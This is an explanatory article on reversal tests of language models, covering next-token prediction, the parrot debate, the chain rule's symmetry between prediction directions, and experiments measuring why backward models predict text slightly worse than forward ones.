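# Reversing next-token prediction as a test of reasoning in language models

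## What is the reversal test, and what is it supposed to reveal?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other chatbots write from left to right, producing each short piece of text based on everything before it. A reversal test reverses this direction in some way and compares the result with that of ordinary running. People usually propose it as a test of reasoning, on the grounds that a model that has worked something out should manage in either direction, while one that only continues familiar wording should do worse in reverse.

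That inference is less secure than it sounds, because at least five different operations are called reversal, and a model can fail at one of them for reasons unrelated to another.

### How a model learns, writes and gets its score

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The developer fixes the list of possible tokens in advance. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) used a list of 50,257 tokens, the same number as OpenAI's GPT-2.

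An autoregressive model produces a sequence one token at a time, basing each token on the ones before it. If it is trained on the sentence "The cat chased the mouse", and each word is one token, it first receives "The" and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with a little for "cat" and "man" and almost none for "of". Training software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "cat", the token that actually came next, would have received a higher probability. The same happens with "The cat" and "chased", and so on to the end of the sentence. A text of *n* tokens gives *n* − 1 such predictions, and developers train models on billions or trillions of tokens.

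During this training, the model always receives the true earlier words as input. To generate text, the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model continues its own output. Chatbot developers add further training stages, including reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model based on scores for complete answers. The finished model still generates one token at a time.

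How good are the predictions? Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as an opening, then "cat" 0.02, "chased" 0.05, "the" 0.5 and "mouse" 0.2, each time given the words before. The probability of the whole sentence is the product:

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.00001

A factorization writes the probability of a text as a product of one-token probabilities in some order, and this one runs left to right. The negative natural logarithms of the factors are 2.30, 3.91, 3.00, 0.69 and 1.61. Their average is the log-loss, 2.30 nats per token, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 10, which means that the model's uncertainty over this sentence was about the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens at every step. Lower is better for both measures. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would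 have a perplexity of 50,257.

Both measures depend only on the probability the model gave the actual token. This model's loss on "mouse" is 1.61 nats whether it has merely stored that "mouse" is common after "chased the" or has some internal representation of cats and what they hunt. The dispute about reasoning is about that difference, which the score does not measure.

### The parrot argument and a reply

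Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) stated the best-known version of this suspicion in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that languages pair form with meaning, but training text contains only form, so a model has nothing to learn meaning from. In their view, a model writes without any intention to communicate and without a model of the world or of the reader's mind. It produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms tend to combine.

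Language models' output often makes good sense, but Bender and colleagues argue that the sense comes from the reader. People habitually form a partial picture of a text's writer, even when there isn't one. To explain models' high scores on tests of language understanding, Bender and colleagues cite studies that removed accidental cues from the questions and showed that the models had been relying on them.

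Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, still holds that language models manipulate only form and imitate the way people use language (*Emily Bender y Alex Hanna*, interview in El País, 2026). In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie count "reasoning" among the words that make probabilistic automation sound human. They also include "chain of thought", the usual name for the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer.

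Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) make an engineering version of the complaint in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*. They object that models generate text token by token without committing to a plan for the whole, and cannot revise an early choice in light of a later one. This objection depends on the direction of prediction, but the parrot argument does not. Bender and colleagues explicitly count models that predict a token from the words on both sides of it as language models, and their argument would apply equally to a model trained backwards. A reversal experiment therefore cannot settle their claim about meaning. At most, it can bear on the narrower claim that these models only continue text.

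The most direct reply accepts that language models are trained to predict the next token but denies that this tells us what goes on inside them. Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares training with evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Training likewise favours whatever internal mechanisms predict the next token well, and a mechanism that adds will do very well at completing "three plus three is". *Anticipation in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that because people usually have a rough idea of where a sentence is going before they start it, a really good predictor of human sentences might have to anticipate too.

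Alexander also cites research at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token task. In his account, the network represents quantities such as the position in the line as spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and it compares the quantities by rotating the curves. A reader would not guess that calculation from the phrase "next-token prediction".

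It is also a calculation about page layout, which is quite different from working out who committed a murder. If the training task doesn't determine the mechanism, a model could also learn a bad one, since a huge store of memorised continuations lowers the loss wherever the stored wording fits. Alexander refutes a quick argument against reasoning in these models, but deciding whether a particular answer came from reasoning still requires evidence about that answer.

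Predictions about behaviour alone have proved to be poor evidence. A reader's comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, another LessWrong post, recalls that an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller claimed no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, yet the argument about what they are doing continues. Both sides need to commit to more exact claims.

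### Two hypotheses that could each be false

Sequential continuity is the hypothesis that a model predicts each token from what usually follows similar wording, without representing what the text describes. Structured inference is the hypothesis that the model computes intermediate facts or steps, and that its output causally depends on them. Bender and colleagues are closest to the first view, though they do not use the term, and Alexander holds the second. Bender debated the broader question of whether language models understand at the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* event. Her opponent was Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model.

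In a simple story, Anna puts a key in a red box and carries the box to the kitchen, and a model is asked where the key is. Both hypotheses can explain the answer "in the kitchen". Under sequential continuity, the model answers "kitchen" because questions of this sort tend to end with the last place the story mentions. Under structured inference, it combines the facts that the key is in the box and the box is in the kitchen. The hypotheses predict different answers if Anna takes the key out and leaves it on a shelf before she carries the box to the kitchen. Sequential continuity still favours "kitchen", while a model that keeps track of the key should answer "on the shelf".

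One correct "shelf" would prove little, since a cleverer habit of wording might cover that case too. Better evidence comes from inside the network. Researchers can look for an internal state that stands for "the key is on the shelf", alter it, and watch the answer. If the answer changes as the altered story would require, sequential continuity is false for that task. If they can find no such state, or if altering the best candidates makes no difference, structured inference is in trouble there. (A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the state may take a form that nobody thought to look for.)

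Sequential continuity is a testable claim only if its defenders accept this kind of result as evidence. If they call every computation "continuation" because the model learned it from text, no experiment could refute them.

Structured inference is a weaker standard than what people usually mean by reasoning, which Quanta Magazine describes as reaching a sound conclusion by linking intermediate steps that logically follow from one another. A model that computes a wrong intermediate fact and relies on it to reach a wrong answer is still performing structured inference. Written steps alone do not show that a model is doing this. Researchers quoted in TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) warn that text may look like human scratch work without serving the same purpose. A written chain of thought is evidence of structured inference if the answer depends on it.

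Different hypotheses may hold for the same model on different tasks. It may complete a proverb from memory but work out a sum by carrying digits, and it may do some of both within one paragraph. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* similarly concludes that the parrot critique as a whole is refuted on some readings, still valid on others, and confused because nobody defined it clearly.

The reversal test reveals less than its popularity suggests about whether a language model reasons or merely continues learned patterns. A model that only continued patterns would handle reversed text smoothly if it had been trained on reversed text, while a careful human reasoner may be helpless when a problem is read to her from the last word to the first. Writers have also drawn the same conclusion from opposite results. The common suspicion is that failure on reversed text is a sign of mere continuation.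 *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) starts from the claim that the training objective favors neither direction, so that models can do equally well on reversed text, and treats this symmetry as marking a boundary between statistical prediction and genuine reasoning. If success and failure both count against reasoning, the test cannot show whether a model reasons. Each kind of reversal should therefore be examined separately to determine what a given result would rule out.

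### Five operations that share a name

The most thorough kind is reversed training. Papadopoulos and colleagues reverse the token order of every text and train a new model on the result. Given "mouse" from "mouse the chased cat The", for example, the model learns to predict "the", the token that came before it in the original sentence. They call this a backward model and the ordinary kind a forward model, and they keep everything but the order identical, including data, architecture and settings. The backward model has been trained only on reversed text, so its losses reflect the texts and how easily a network learns them, not a mismatch with earlier training. *LEDOM* (2025), a report on a large backward model, raises a further question about such a model's answers: what reasoning emerges when it conditions on conclusions to predict premises?

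In a reversed-input test, an experimenter gives a model already trained on forward text material whose tokens, words or problem steps are in the wrong order. The test is harsh because the model's training data contained very little text of that sort. A failure may show that the model's apparent reasoning depended on the usual order. It may also show only that the material was unfamiliar, much as a fluent reader stumbles over mirror writing.

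A reversed question swaps the cue and the answer of a fact the model has learned, but is still written in normal word order. Suppose a model has learned that "Marta Oller designed the Calder bridge" (an invented fact). It answers correctly when asked what Marta Oller designed, but may fail when asked who designed the Calder bridge. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. The test is run on a finished model, though experimenters may first train it briefly on invented facts to control which wording it has seen. The result is evidence about how the model stores and retrieves facts, not about whether it can draw inferences from facts given in the prompt.

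Another variant is reordered output, in which the question stays the same but the model writes the answer in a different order. When people add 58 and 67 on paper, they start with the units because carries move left. A model that writes the answer, 125, from left to right has to write the "1" before it has written anything about the carries. If it writes 5, then 2, then 1, each digit depends only on the two digits in its column and one carry. Experimenters usually get this order by training the model on answers in that form, but they can also instruct an already trained model to use it. A gain after training is weaker evidence of what the original model could do than a gain from an instruction.

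The last operation, any-order generation, needs a different kind of model. A masked diffusion language model starts from blanked-out positions and fills them in over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. Wyatt and colleagues place such models in a family that refines the whole output over repeated rounds. Their training differs from the start because they have to learn to fill gaps anywhere in a text. After training, an experimenter can make the same model generate in different orders, or let it begin with its most confident predictions, and compare the results without retraining.

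### Shannon's guessing game

Papadopoulos and colleagues trace the question to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who asked it in 1951 with a human as the predictor.

In Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, with the space counted as a twenty-seventh letter. In one version he kept guessing until he was right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. In a passage of 102 characters, the guesser got 79 on the first attempt and needed more than five attempts for only eight. Like log-loss, the number of guesses is low when there is little uncertainty. Shannon used the counts to calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy of English, its average uncertainty per letter. Context helped, since the first guess was right in 80 cases out of 100 when a hundred letters were known, compared with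 about 18 per cent of the time for the best guess, a space, when none were.

Shannon ran one experiment in which the subject guessed the letter *before* those he already knew. On two samples of 101 letters from the same source, the first guess was right 70 times going forwards and 66 times in reverse. Four letters took more than eight guesses going forwards, compared with nine letters in reverse. Shannon called the reverse task "subjectively much more difficult" but said the scores were only slightly poorer.

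A gap of four letters in 101, from one guesser and two short passages, is too small to establish a difference between the forward and backward scores. It is more interesting that the scores were so close even though guessing backwards took more effort. A fluent speaker guessing forwards can follow the flow of the sentence. Guessing backwards, he probably has to search for words that fit the ending he has, trying and discarding them, which looks more like deliberate reasoning. The extra effort did not come from extra uncertainty in the language, since Shannon notes that the entropy he calculates from blocks of adjacent letters is the same in both directions.

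## What should reversal do to a text predictor, according to probability theory?

Shannon's remark that English has the same entropy in both directions follows from the chain rule of probability, which applies to every predictor, including one that does no reasoning. For a perfect predictor, reversing the text changes the loss on each token but not the total loss, so we can't infer how the predictor works from equal scores in the two directions.

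### One probability, two products

Suppose that of 100 two-word texts, 20 begin with "black", 10 end with "cat" and 5 are "black cat". A forward predictor gives "black" a probability of 20/100 and then gives "cat" 5/20, because 5 of the 20 texts that begin with "black" end with "cat". The product is 0.05. A backward predictor gives "cat" 10/100 and then "black" 5/10, and the product is again 0.05. Both products equal the share of the 100 texts that are "black cat", which doesn't depend on which word is predicted first.

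For a text of three tokens, the two factorizations are:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₃) × P(x₂ | x₃) × P(x₁ | x₂, x₃)

The vertical bar means "given". Each conditional probability is a ratio, for example P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₁, x₂) / P(x₁). When we multiply the factors in a line, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving the probability of the whole text. This is the chain rule. In *Backwards Compatible*, Luo and Love (2025) write it out for "The cat sat on the mat" forwards, backwards and in a shuffled order that begins with "sat". In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that the product is the same for any fixed order.

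Taking negative logarithms turns these products into sums of token losses. Forwards, the loss is 1.61 nats for "black" and 1.39 for "cat". Backwards, it is 2.30 for "cat" and 0.69 for "black". Both pairs add up to ln 20, or about 3 nats.

The equality holds only if every token counts towards the score. If an experimenter leaves out the first token the model reads, because the model had nothing to predict it from, "black cat" scores 1.39 nats forwards and 0.69 backwards. The gap arises only because each direction leaves out a different token. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by putting a start marker before every text, so that the model also predicts the first real token.

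### Eighty-one multiplications

Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate the rule with the 81 strings of the form A×B=CD, where A and B are digits from 1 to 9 and CD is their product, written with a leading zero if necessary (2×3=06). If all the strings are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/81 and a total surprisal of ln 81, or 4.39 nats.

In the forward direction, a perfect predictor has a loss of ln 9, about 2.20 nats, on A, because A can be any of nine digits. Its loss on B is the same. Its loss on C and D is zero, because A and B determine the product.

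A backward predictor starts 3×4=12 from its last digit. Twelve of the 81 strings end in 2, so the loss on D is ln(81/12), or 1.91 nats. Four of those twelve have the product 12 (2×6, 3×4, 4×3 and 6×2), so the loss on C is ln 3, or 1.10. B is 4 in one of those four, so its loss is ln 4, or 1.39, and A is then certain. The way the loss is spread across the digits also varies from string to string. Only 7×7 makes 49, so a backward predictor that has read "49" can predict both sevens with no loss.

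| Nats per digit | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, any string | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 4.39 |
| Backwards, 3×4=12 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.91 | 4.39 |
| Backwards, 7×7=49 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 3.01 | 4.39 |

(The digits' costs add up to 4.40 only because of rounding.)

Arithmetic helps the two predictors in different places. The forward one needs multiplication to predict C and D with no loss, while the backward one needs to identify which numbers are products and how to divide them. Suppose a forward model has learned how common each product is but can't multiply. Its loss is 4.39 nats on A and B, plus 3.01 on the "12", which is the product in 4 of the 81 strings. A backward model with the same limitation has a loss of 3.01 nats on the "12" and then 4.39 on the two digits, which it can't connect to the product. Both losses total 7.40 nats. The chain rule makes the totals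 equal even when the models' probabilities are wrong, provided that both models use the same joint distribution.

Papadopoulos and colleagues write a model's average total loss as the entropy of the text plus a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The entropy is the same in both directions, so if a backward model has a higher loss, it must have learned the text less well. They found that backward models had a slightly higher loss on real text.

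A lookup table of the 81 strings would score 4.39 nats in both directions, and so would a program that actually multiplied and divided.

### A continuity machine that reverses perfectly

A machine even simpler than the lookup table, which at least contains correct sums, shows why good performance in reverse is no sign of reasoning. Its only words are "red", "green" and "blue", which it usually repeats in that order. After each word, it writes the next one in the cycle with probability 0.9 and skips to the one after with probability 0.1. Each choice depends only on the last word, and the words describe nothing.

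What would a backward predictor of this text have to know? If the current word is "green", the word before it was either "red", followed by the usual step, or "blue", followed by a skip. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. In the long run every word makes up a third of the text, so:

P(previous is red | current is green) = (1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3) = 0.9

P(previous is blue | current is green) = (1/3 × 0.1) / (1/3) = 0.1

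The same calculation works for the other two words. The backward predictor is the same kind of machine, but it runs round the cycle the other way. Its uncertainty at each step is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats, the same as the forward machine's.

The text still has an obvious direction. "Red green" appears nine times as often as "green red", so anyone who knew the cycle could tell from a short sample whether the text had been reversed. Thomas Cover uses a similar three-state chain to make the same point in *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*. He proves that, for any process whose statistics don't change over time, the present is exactly as uncertain given a stretch of the past as it is given an equally long stretch of the future. He calls this "somewhat surprising" because it holds even when the direction of time is obvious.

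An ideal reasoner with the right probabilities for whole texts would pass the same test for the same reason. So would the three-word machine, which relies only on sequential continuity. We therefore can't use equal performance in both directions to distinguish between them.

Unequal performance is no better as evidence of reasoning, because the two directions can require different amounts of memory. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) describes a process that writes only zeros and ones. The process writes a random bit. If it's a 1, the process writes another 1 and starts again. If it's a 0, the process writes a second random bit, then a 1, and starts again. To predict this text as well as possible, a forward predictor has to distinguish three situations: the next symbol is a first random bit, a second random bit, or a compulsory 1. A backward predictor has to distinguish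 four. If the random bits are fair coin flips, the backward predictor must hold 1.85 bits of information on average, compared with 1.52 for the forward predictor, although the uncertainty per symbol is 0.6 bits in both directions.

*Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (Ellison, Mahoney and colleagues, 2011) analyses a process that takes a finite number of states to predict in one direction and infinitely many in the other. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) also notes that a finite forward predictor doesn't guarantee a finite reverse one. A predictor with limited memory can therefore do worse backwards even on text that requires no reasoning.

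### Why a backward model is a second model

In principle, a forward model also defines backward probabilities. It assigns a probability to every complete text, and any conditional probability is a ratio of sums of those probabilities. The sums are difficult to compute because they cover so many texts.

Suppose an experimenter knows only the last token of a ten-token text and wants the forward model's probability for the ninth. The model can't read the last token first, so the experimenter has to take each candidate for the ninth token, put every possible sequence of eight tokens in front of it, and add up the probabilities of all the resulting texts. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that means about 4 × 10³⁷ openings per candidate. The three-word machine doesn't need this sum, only one multiplication and one division, because only the neighbouring word matters there, whereas in real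 text a word ten pages back may matter.

An experimenter could try to estimate another order's probabilities by letting the model write many texts and keeping the ones with the right ending, but very few would have it. Luo and colleagues consider it infeasible to approximate these probabilities by sampling from a single model on large text corpora. They conclude that researchers have to train a separate model for each order on the same texts.

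The calculation is easy when there are few candidates. To find the missing digit in "?×4=12", an experimenter can use the forward model to score all nine complete strings, then pick the most probable one. A forward model may therefore contain information about the reverse direction that never appears when it generates text from left to right.

The backward model in a reversed-training experiment is therefore a separate network. Its success or failure on a problem doesn't establish whether the forward model can solve that problem, or how.

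### Is the training objective blind to direction?

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) extends the symmetry from scores to training. Its central theorem is that for any setting of a network's internal numbers, there is a matching setting whose loss on reversed text exactly equals the original's loss on ordinary text. The theorem assumes that the software that cuts text into tokens produces the same tokens in mirror order, and that the network's position labels can be flipped. Sahasrabudhe infers that matched training runs in the two directions should have indistinguishable learning curves. The paper reports no experiments.

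Sahasrabudhe's proof reverses both the text and the causal mask, which hides later tokens from each position in a forward model. If "The cat chased" is stored as "chased cat The" and the mask is flipped too, the network still predicts "cat" from "The" and "chased" from "The cat", so it's the same forward model. A real backward model keeps the usual mask and has to predict "cat" from "chased". That is a different probability, and the theorem doesn't show that a network can learn it as easily. The random-bit process is a counterexample to any general claim that it can, because a predictor with only three states can be perfect forwards but not backwards.

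The loss formula doesn't favor forward order over backward order, and the lowest possible loss is the same for both. Sahasrabudhe is therefore right that the objective alone can't explain why a chain of thought runs from premises to conclusions. The explanation has to involve the text or some later stage of training.

A model can still learn the direction of language even though its training objective treats both directions the same. Sahasrabudhe measures that direction by time-reversal divergence, which is the average log ratio, per token, between the probability of a text and the probability of the same text reversed. For the three-word cycle it is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.76 nats per word, which is large. A model can reach the lowest loss on this text only by learning the probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, that produce this divergence.

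The divergence also predicts how much a forward model's loss rises on reversed text if the model isn't retrained. The three-word machine's loss on its own output is 0.325 nats per word. When that output is reversed, the machine still gives "green" the highest probability after "red", but the next word is usually "blue", so its loss rises by exactly the divergence, to 2.08. Guessing uniformly among the three words would give a loss of only 1.10. If the machine could relearn its probabilities, it would predict the reversed text as well as the original.

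A follow-up, *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025), reports an experiment on 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings. In one version, each B string was paired with five A strings. A small GPT-2 trained from scratch to predict B from A had one right answer for each A, so its lowest possible loss was zero. Another, trained to predict A from B, had five equally good answers, so its lowest possible loss was ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The chain rule still holds for the whole pair, but the minimums differ because the loss covers only the predicted string, not the one given. The A-to-B model ended 0.91 nats above its minimum and the B-to-A model 2.07 above, a gap of 1.16. When each A had its own B, there was no gap.

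Sahasrabudhe attributes the gap to how such networks learn, arguing that the data favour neither direction. That's doubtful, because the A-to-B model had 8,000 answers to memorise, each paired with five cues, while the B-to-A model had 40,000. The zero gap in the one-to-one case is also weak support, because both models were still 3.60 nats above their minimum and had learned the pairs poorly. A GPT-2 already trained on English showed a gap of only 0.06 nats with five strings per cue, and with eight it did slightly better in the supposedly harder direction.

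Even the size of the gap is uncertain. For comparison, Sahasrabudhe trained a plainer network that guesses all eight characters at once. Because it can't coordinate its guesses, its loss on a whole string with five possible answers could hardly fall below about 12 nats. The reported loss is 2.30, which makes sense only as an average per character, but the 1.61 that Sahasrabudhe subtracts is a minimum for a whole string.

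The experiment swaps cue and answer but leaves the characters of each string in their normal order, so it resembles a reversed question more than reversed training and doesn't test the theorem. Sahasrabudhe cautions that results from random strings can't support conclusions about reasoning or natural language.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Neither sequential continuity nor structured inference predicts the effect of reversal without an added assumption about what the model saw in training and how hard the reverse task is. The table lists the resulting predictions for each of the five operations. Where the last column has "Same", that result can't favour one hypothesis over the other.

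| Operation | Sequential continuity | Structured inference | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed training | Same minimum total loss as forwards; a gap in practice if the reverse patterns need more memory or training | Same minimum total loss as forwards; a gap in practice if the reverse steps need more computation | **Same**, for equal losses and for a gap |
| Reversed input to a forward model | High loss, and wrong answers unless the training text included similar reversed material | High loss, but right answers to new problems if the model can first restore the order | **Same** for high loss and for failure; different for success on new problems |
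| Reversed question about a fact from training | Failure unless the training text also had the fact the other way round | Success if the model can retrieve the fact from either end; failure if it can't, however well it reasons with facts it does retrieve | **Same** for failure; different for success on a fact that the training text gave only one way round |
| Reordered output | After training on the new order, a gain if each token depends on fewer others; after an instruction alone, a loss if the order is unfamiliar | After training on the new order, a gain if each token depends on fewer others; after an instruction alone, a gain if intermediate results now come first | **Same** after training; different after an instruction alone |
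| Any-order generation | Same total loss in every order for a perfect model; in practice, best results beside words already in place | Same total loss in every order for a perfect model; in practice, best results when intermediate facts come before whatever depends on them | **Same** for a perfect model; different for which order works best in practice |

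## How much worse do models predict text backwards, and why?

On real text, a backward model usually finishes training with a loss 0.5 to 3 per cent higher than a matching forward model's. By the chain rule, perfect models would have the same loss in both directions, so the gap has to come from what the networks manage to learn.

Researchers noticed the difference during a theatre project. In 2020, Clément Hongler, a professor at the Swiss university EPFL, and Jérémie Wenger were working on a chatbot that would improvise alongside actors, Hongler recalls in EPFL's *Large Language Models feel the direction of time*. Improvisers often know how a story should end before they know how to get there, so the two trained models to tell a story backwards from its last line. These models predicted text slightly less well than forward models. Hongler and Wenger later set out with Vassilis Papadopoulos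 to test whether this was true in general.

### Matched models in eleven languages

Papadopoulos and colleagues took their text from CC-100, a large collection of web pages sorted by language. For each language, they built one tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and used it in both directions. They put a start marker before the first token each model read, and gave the forward and backward models the same passages in the same order. The models in the main pair had 405 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), read up to 256 tokens at a time and trained on about 27 billion tokens.

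On English passages kept out of training, the forward model's loss was 2.880 nats per token and the backward model's was 2.902, which is 0.76 per cent higher. In French the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a gap of 2.65 per cent. The forward and backward perplexities were 17.8 and 18.2 in English, and 16.2 and 17.5 in French. Model size matters much more than direction at this scale, since the French backward model still predicted better than a forward model with 162 million parameters. But in English the extra 0.022 nats per token adds up to 5.6 nats over 255 tokens, so the backward model typically gave a passage about 1/270 of the probability that the forward model gave it.

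The gap grew with the size of the model:

| Parameters (millions) | 4.9 | 13.7 | 22.0 | 55.6 | 162 | 405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra backward loss, English | −0.33% | +0.10% | +0.11% | +0.26% | +0.49% | +0.76% |
| Extra backward loss, French | +0.15% | +0.63% | +1.49% | +1.64% | +2.07% | +2.65% |

The smallest English model did better backwards. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and results vary somewhat by chance from run to run. When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a pair of 405-million-parameter models on Greek four times, the gap was 2.46 per cent, give or take 0.18. If small English models vary about as much, gaps of 0.10 and 0.11 per cent are indistinguishable from zero, but a gap of 0.76 per cent is too large to dismiss that way.

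GPT models are transformers, which look back at all earlier tokens at once. The researchers also tried two older designs, GRUs and LSTMs, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary. The smallest of each again did slightly better backwards in English, by 0.07 and 0.27 per cent. The largest did worse backwards, by 0.34 and 0.15 per cent in English and by more than 0.6 per cent in French. The transformer's design therefore can't fully explain why models predict text worse backwards.

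The gap also widened in both languages when Papadopoulos and colleagues increased the amount of text a model could see from 16 tokens to 512. They had expected this. A model that sees only two tokens has to learn how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in either direction, so any difficulty specific to one direction must involve connections between more distant tokens. An older study that they cite fits this pattern, since backward prediction seemed slightly easier for its trigram models, which have only two words of context.

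Models were also worse at predicting text backwards in six other languages. At 405 million parameters, the gap ranged from 0.94 per cent in Turkish to 2.4 per cent in Greek. At 1.6 billion parameters, it was wider in German, Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese, and grew most in Vietnamese, from 1.67 to 2.81 per cent. Larger models don't seem to remove the gap, since researchers at Apple found one of 2.1 to 2.4 per cent in models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

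Reviewers of the study suggested testing Hebrew, Arabic and Tagalog. Hebrew and Arabic are written from right to left, but computers store their words in the order people say them, so "forward" means the same thing as in English. Tagalog puts the verb first, which few languages do. The gap between forward and backward prediction was 2.37 per cent for Hebrew, 1.91 per cent for Arabic and 1.48 per cent for Tagalog.

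The experiments support a consistent forward advantage in reasonably large models with a reasonably long context. Hongler went further, telling EPFL that backward prediction is "always a few percent worse" and that the effect appears in any large language model. The gap in English is smaller than a few percent, and some small models predicted text better backwards. Nobody has explained why the forward advantage is more than three times as large in French as in English.

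### Were the two directions scoring the same text?

An error in the set-up could produce a gap as small as one or two per cent. Luo and colleagues argue that several earlier comparisons contained such errors and inadvertently scored different texts in the two directions. They fault some studies, including an earlier one by members of their own team, for leaving out the start marker, so that each model skipped a different token. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a marker, but Luo and colleagues fault them for building a new tokenizer on reversed text.

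A byte-pair encoding tokenizer starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often. If it is trained on reversed text, it can learn different tokens. The forward and backward models then no longer predict the same tokens in opposite orders, so the chain rule doesn't determine how their losses should compare.

The charge is correct in principle but does little damage to the 2024 result. All the losses reported above come from tokenizers built on ordinary text and shared by both models. The reversed tokenizer appeared only in an additional check, as Luo and colleagues concede in an appendix. Papadopoulos and colleagues had worried that a tokenizer built on forward text might produce pieces that suit a forward model. So they reversed the Greek and French collections letter by letter, built new tokenizers on the result and trained new pairs of models. The forward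 advantage barely changed. (In French, the reversed tokenizer made both models slightly worse.)

The 2024 study used the same tokenizer for both models, so they predicted the same tokens. Those tokens could still favour one direction, and testing for that requires a second tokenizer with the opposite bias, which the study also used.

Luo and colleagues then ran their own controlled comparison. They trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, using three model sizes and three token orders, with three random starting points for each combination. Each passage, including a start marker, filled the model's 1,024-token window. Every model used the same tokenizer and received the passages in the same sequence, so the training data differed only in the order of tokens within each passage.

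Across 9,413 test passages, forward and backward perplexities had a correlation of 0.995. Passages that were hard in one direction were hard in the other, as one would expect if both models were approaching the same minimum. The backward models still had a constant penalty, which a correlation can't show. The forward models had lower perplexity on average at all three sizes.

Luo and colleagues divide the forward model's average advantage over the backward model by the standard deviation of that advantage across passages. The result was 0.19 at 124 million parameters, 0.42 at 355 million and 0.67 at 774 million. If the differences are normally distributed, the forward model did better on about 58 per cent of passages at the smallest size and 75 per cent at the largest.

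The result for the smallest models is weak. Two forward models of that size that differed only in their random starting point were 0.31 standard deviations apart on average, more than the effect of direction. At 774 million parameters that gap was only 0.14, so the effect of direction is clear. A stricter method applied to very different text gave the same result as the 2024 study, including that the effect grows with model size.

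### Easy to multiply, hard to factor

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that a network may find one direction harder to learn, even though the minimum loss is the same for both, because some computations are easy to carry out and hard to undo. Their example is a larger version of the 81 multiplication strings from the previous section.

Each string contains two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product. The product's digits are reversed because networks learn to multiply more easily when they can write the units first. With primes padded to four digits, 19 × 23 = 437 becomes "0019 × 0023 ↔ 73400000". A forward model reads the primes and then predicts their product. A backward model starts from the other end, so it predicts the product, then the larger prime, then the smaller.

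There are 9,592 primes below 100,000, which makes about 46 million pairs. A perfect predictor would need the logarithm of that number, 17.64 nats, for a string in either direction. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a GPT-2 of the 405-million-parameter size each way on 100 million examples:

| Nats per string | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.64 |
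| Forward model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.20 |
| Perfect predictor, backwards | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.64 |
| Backward model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 29.99 |

(The first row is out by 0.01 because of rounding. The text of the study gives 30.2 for the backward model's total, but its own figures for the three parts add up to 29.99.)

The forward model predicted the primes as well as any model could. Its loss on the product was 4.55 nats, even though the primes fully determine the product. Guessing the ten digits at random would give a loss of 23.03 nats, so the model had learned most of multiplication but not all of it.

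The backward model's loss on the two primes was 8.43 nats, even though it had already seen their product, which determines both. Almost all of that loss came from the larger prime. Without any information about the product, the larger prime carries 8.98 nats of uncertainty, so seeing the whole product reduced the loss by only 0.57 nats. Knowing just the product's approximate size would reduce it by about as much (0.58 nats if primes were evenly spread), so the model may have learned nothing about factoring beyond the fact that larger products tend to have larger factors. It could divide, however. Given the product and the larger prime, it predicted the smaller prime almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.02 nats.

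About half of the difference between the two models arises because the backward model also had to identify which ten-digit numbers are products of two such primes. Its loss on the product was 21.56 nats, 3.92 more than necessary. This is little better than blind guessing, which would give a loss of 23.03 nats. Using only the fact that these products nearly always end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would reduce that to 22.11.

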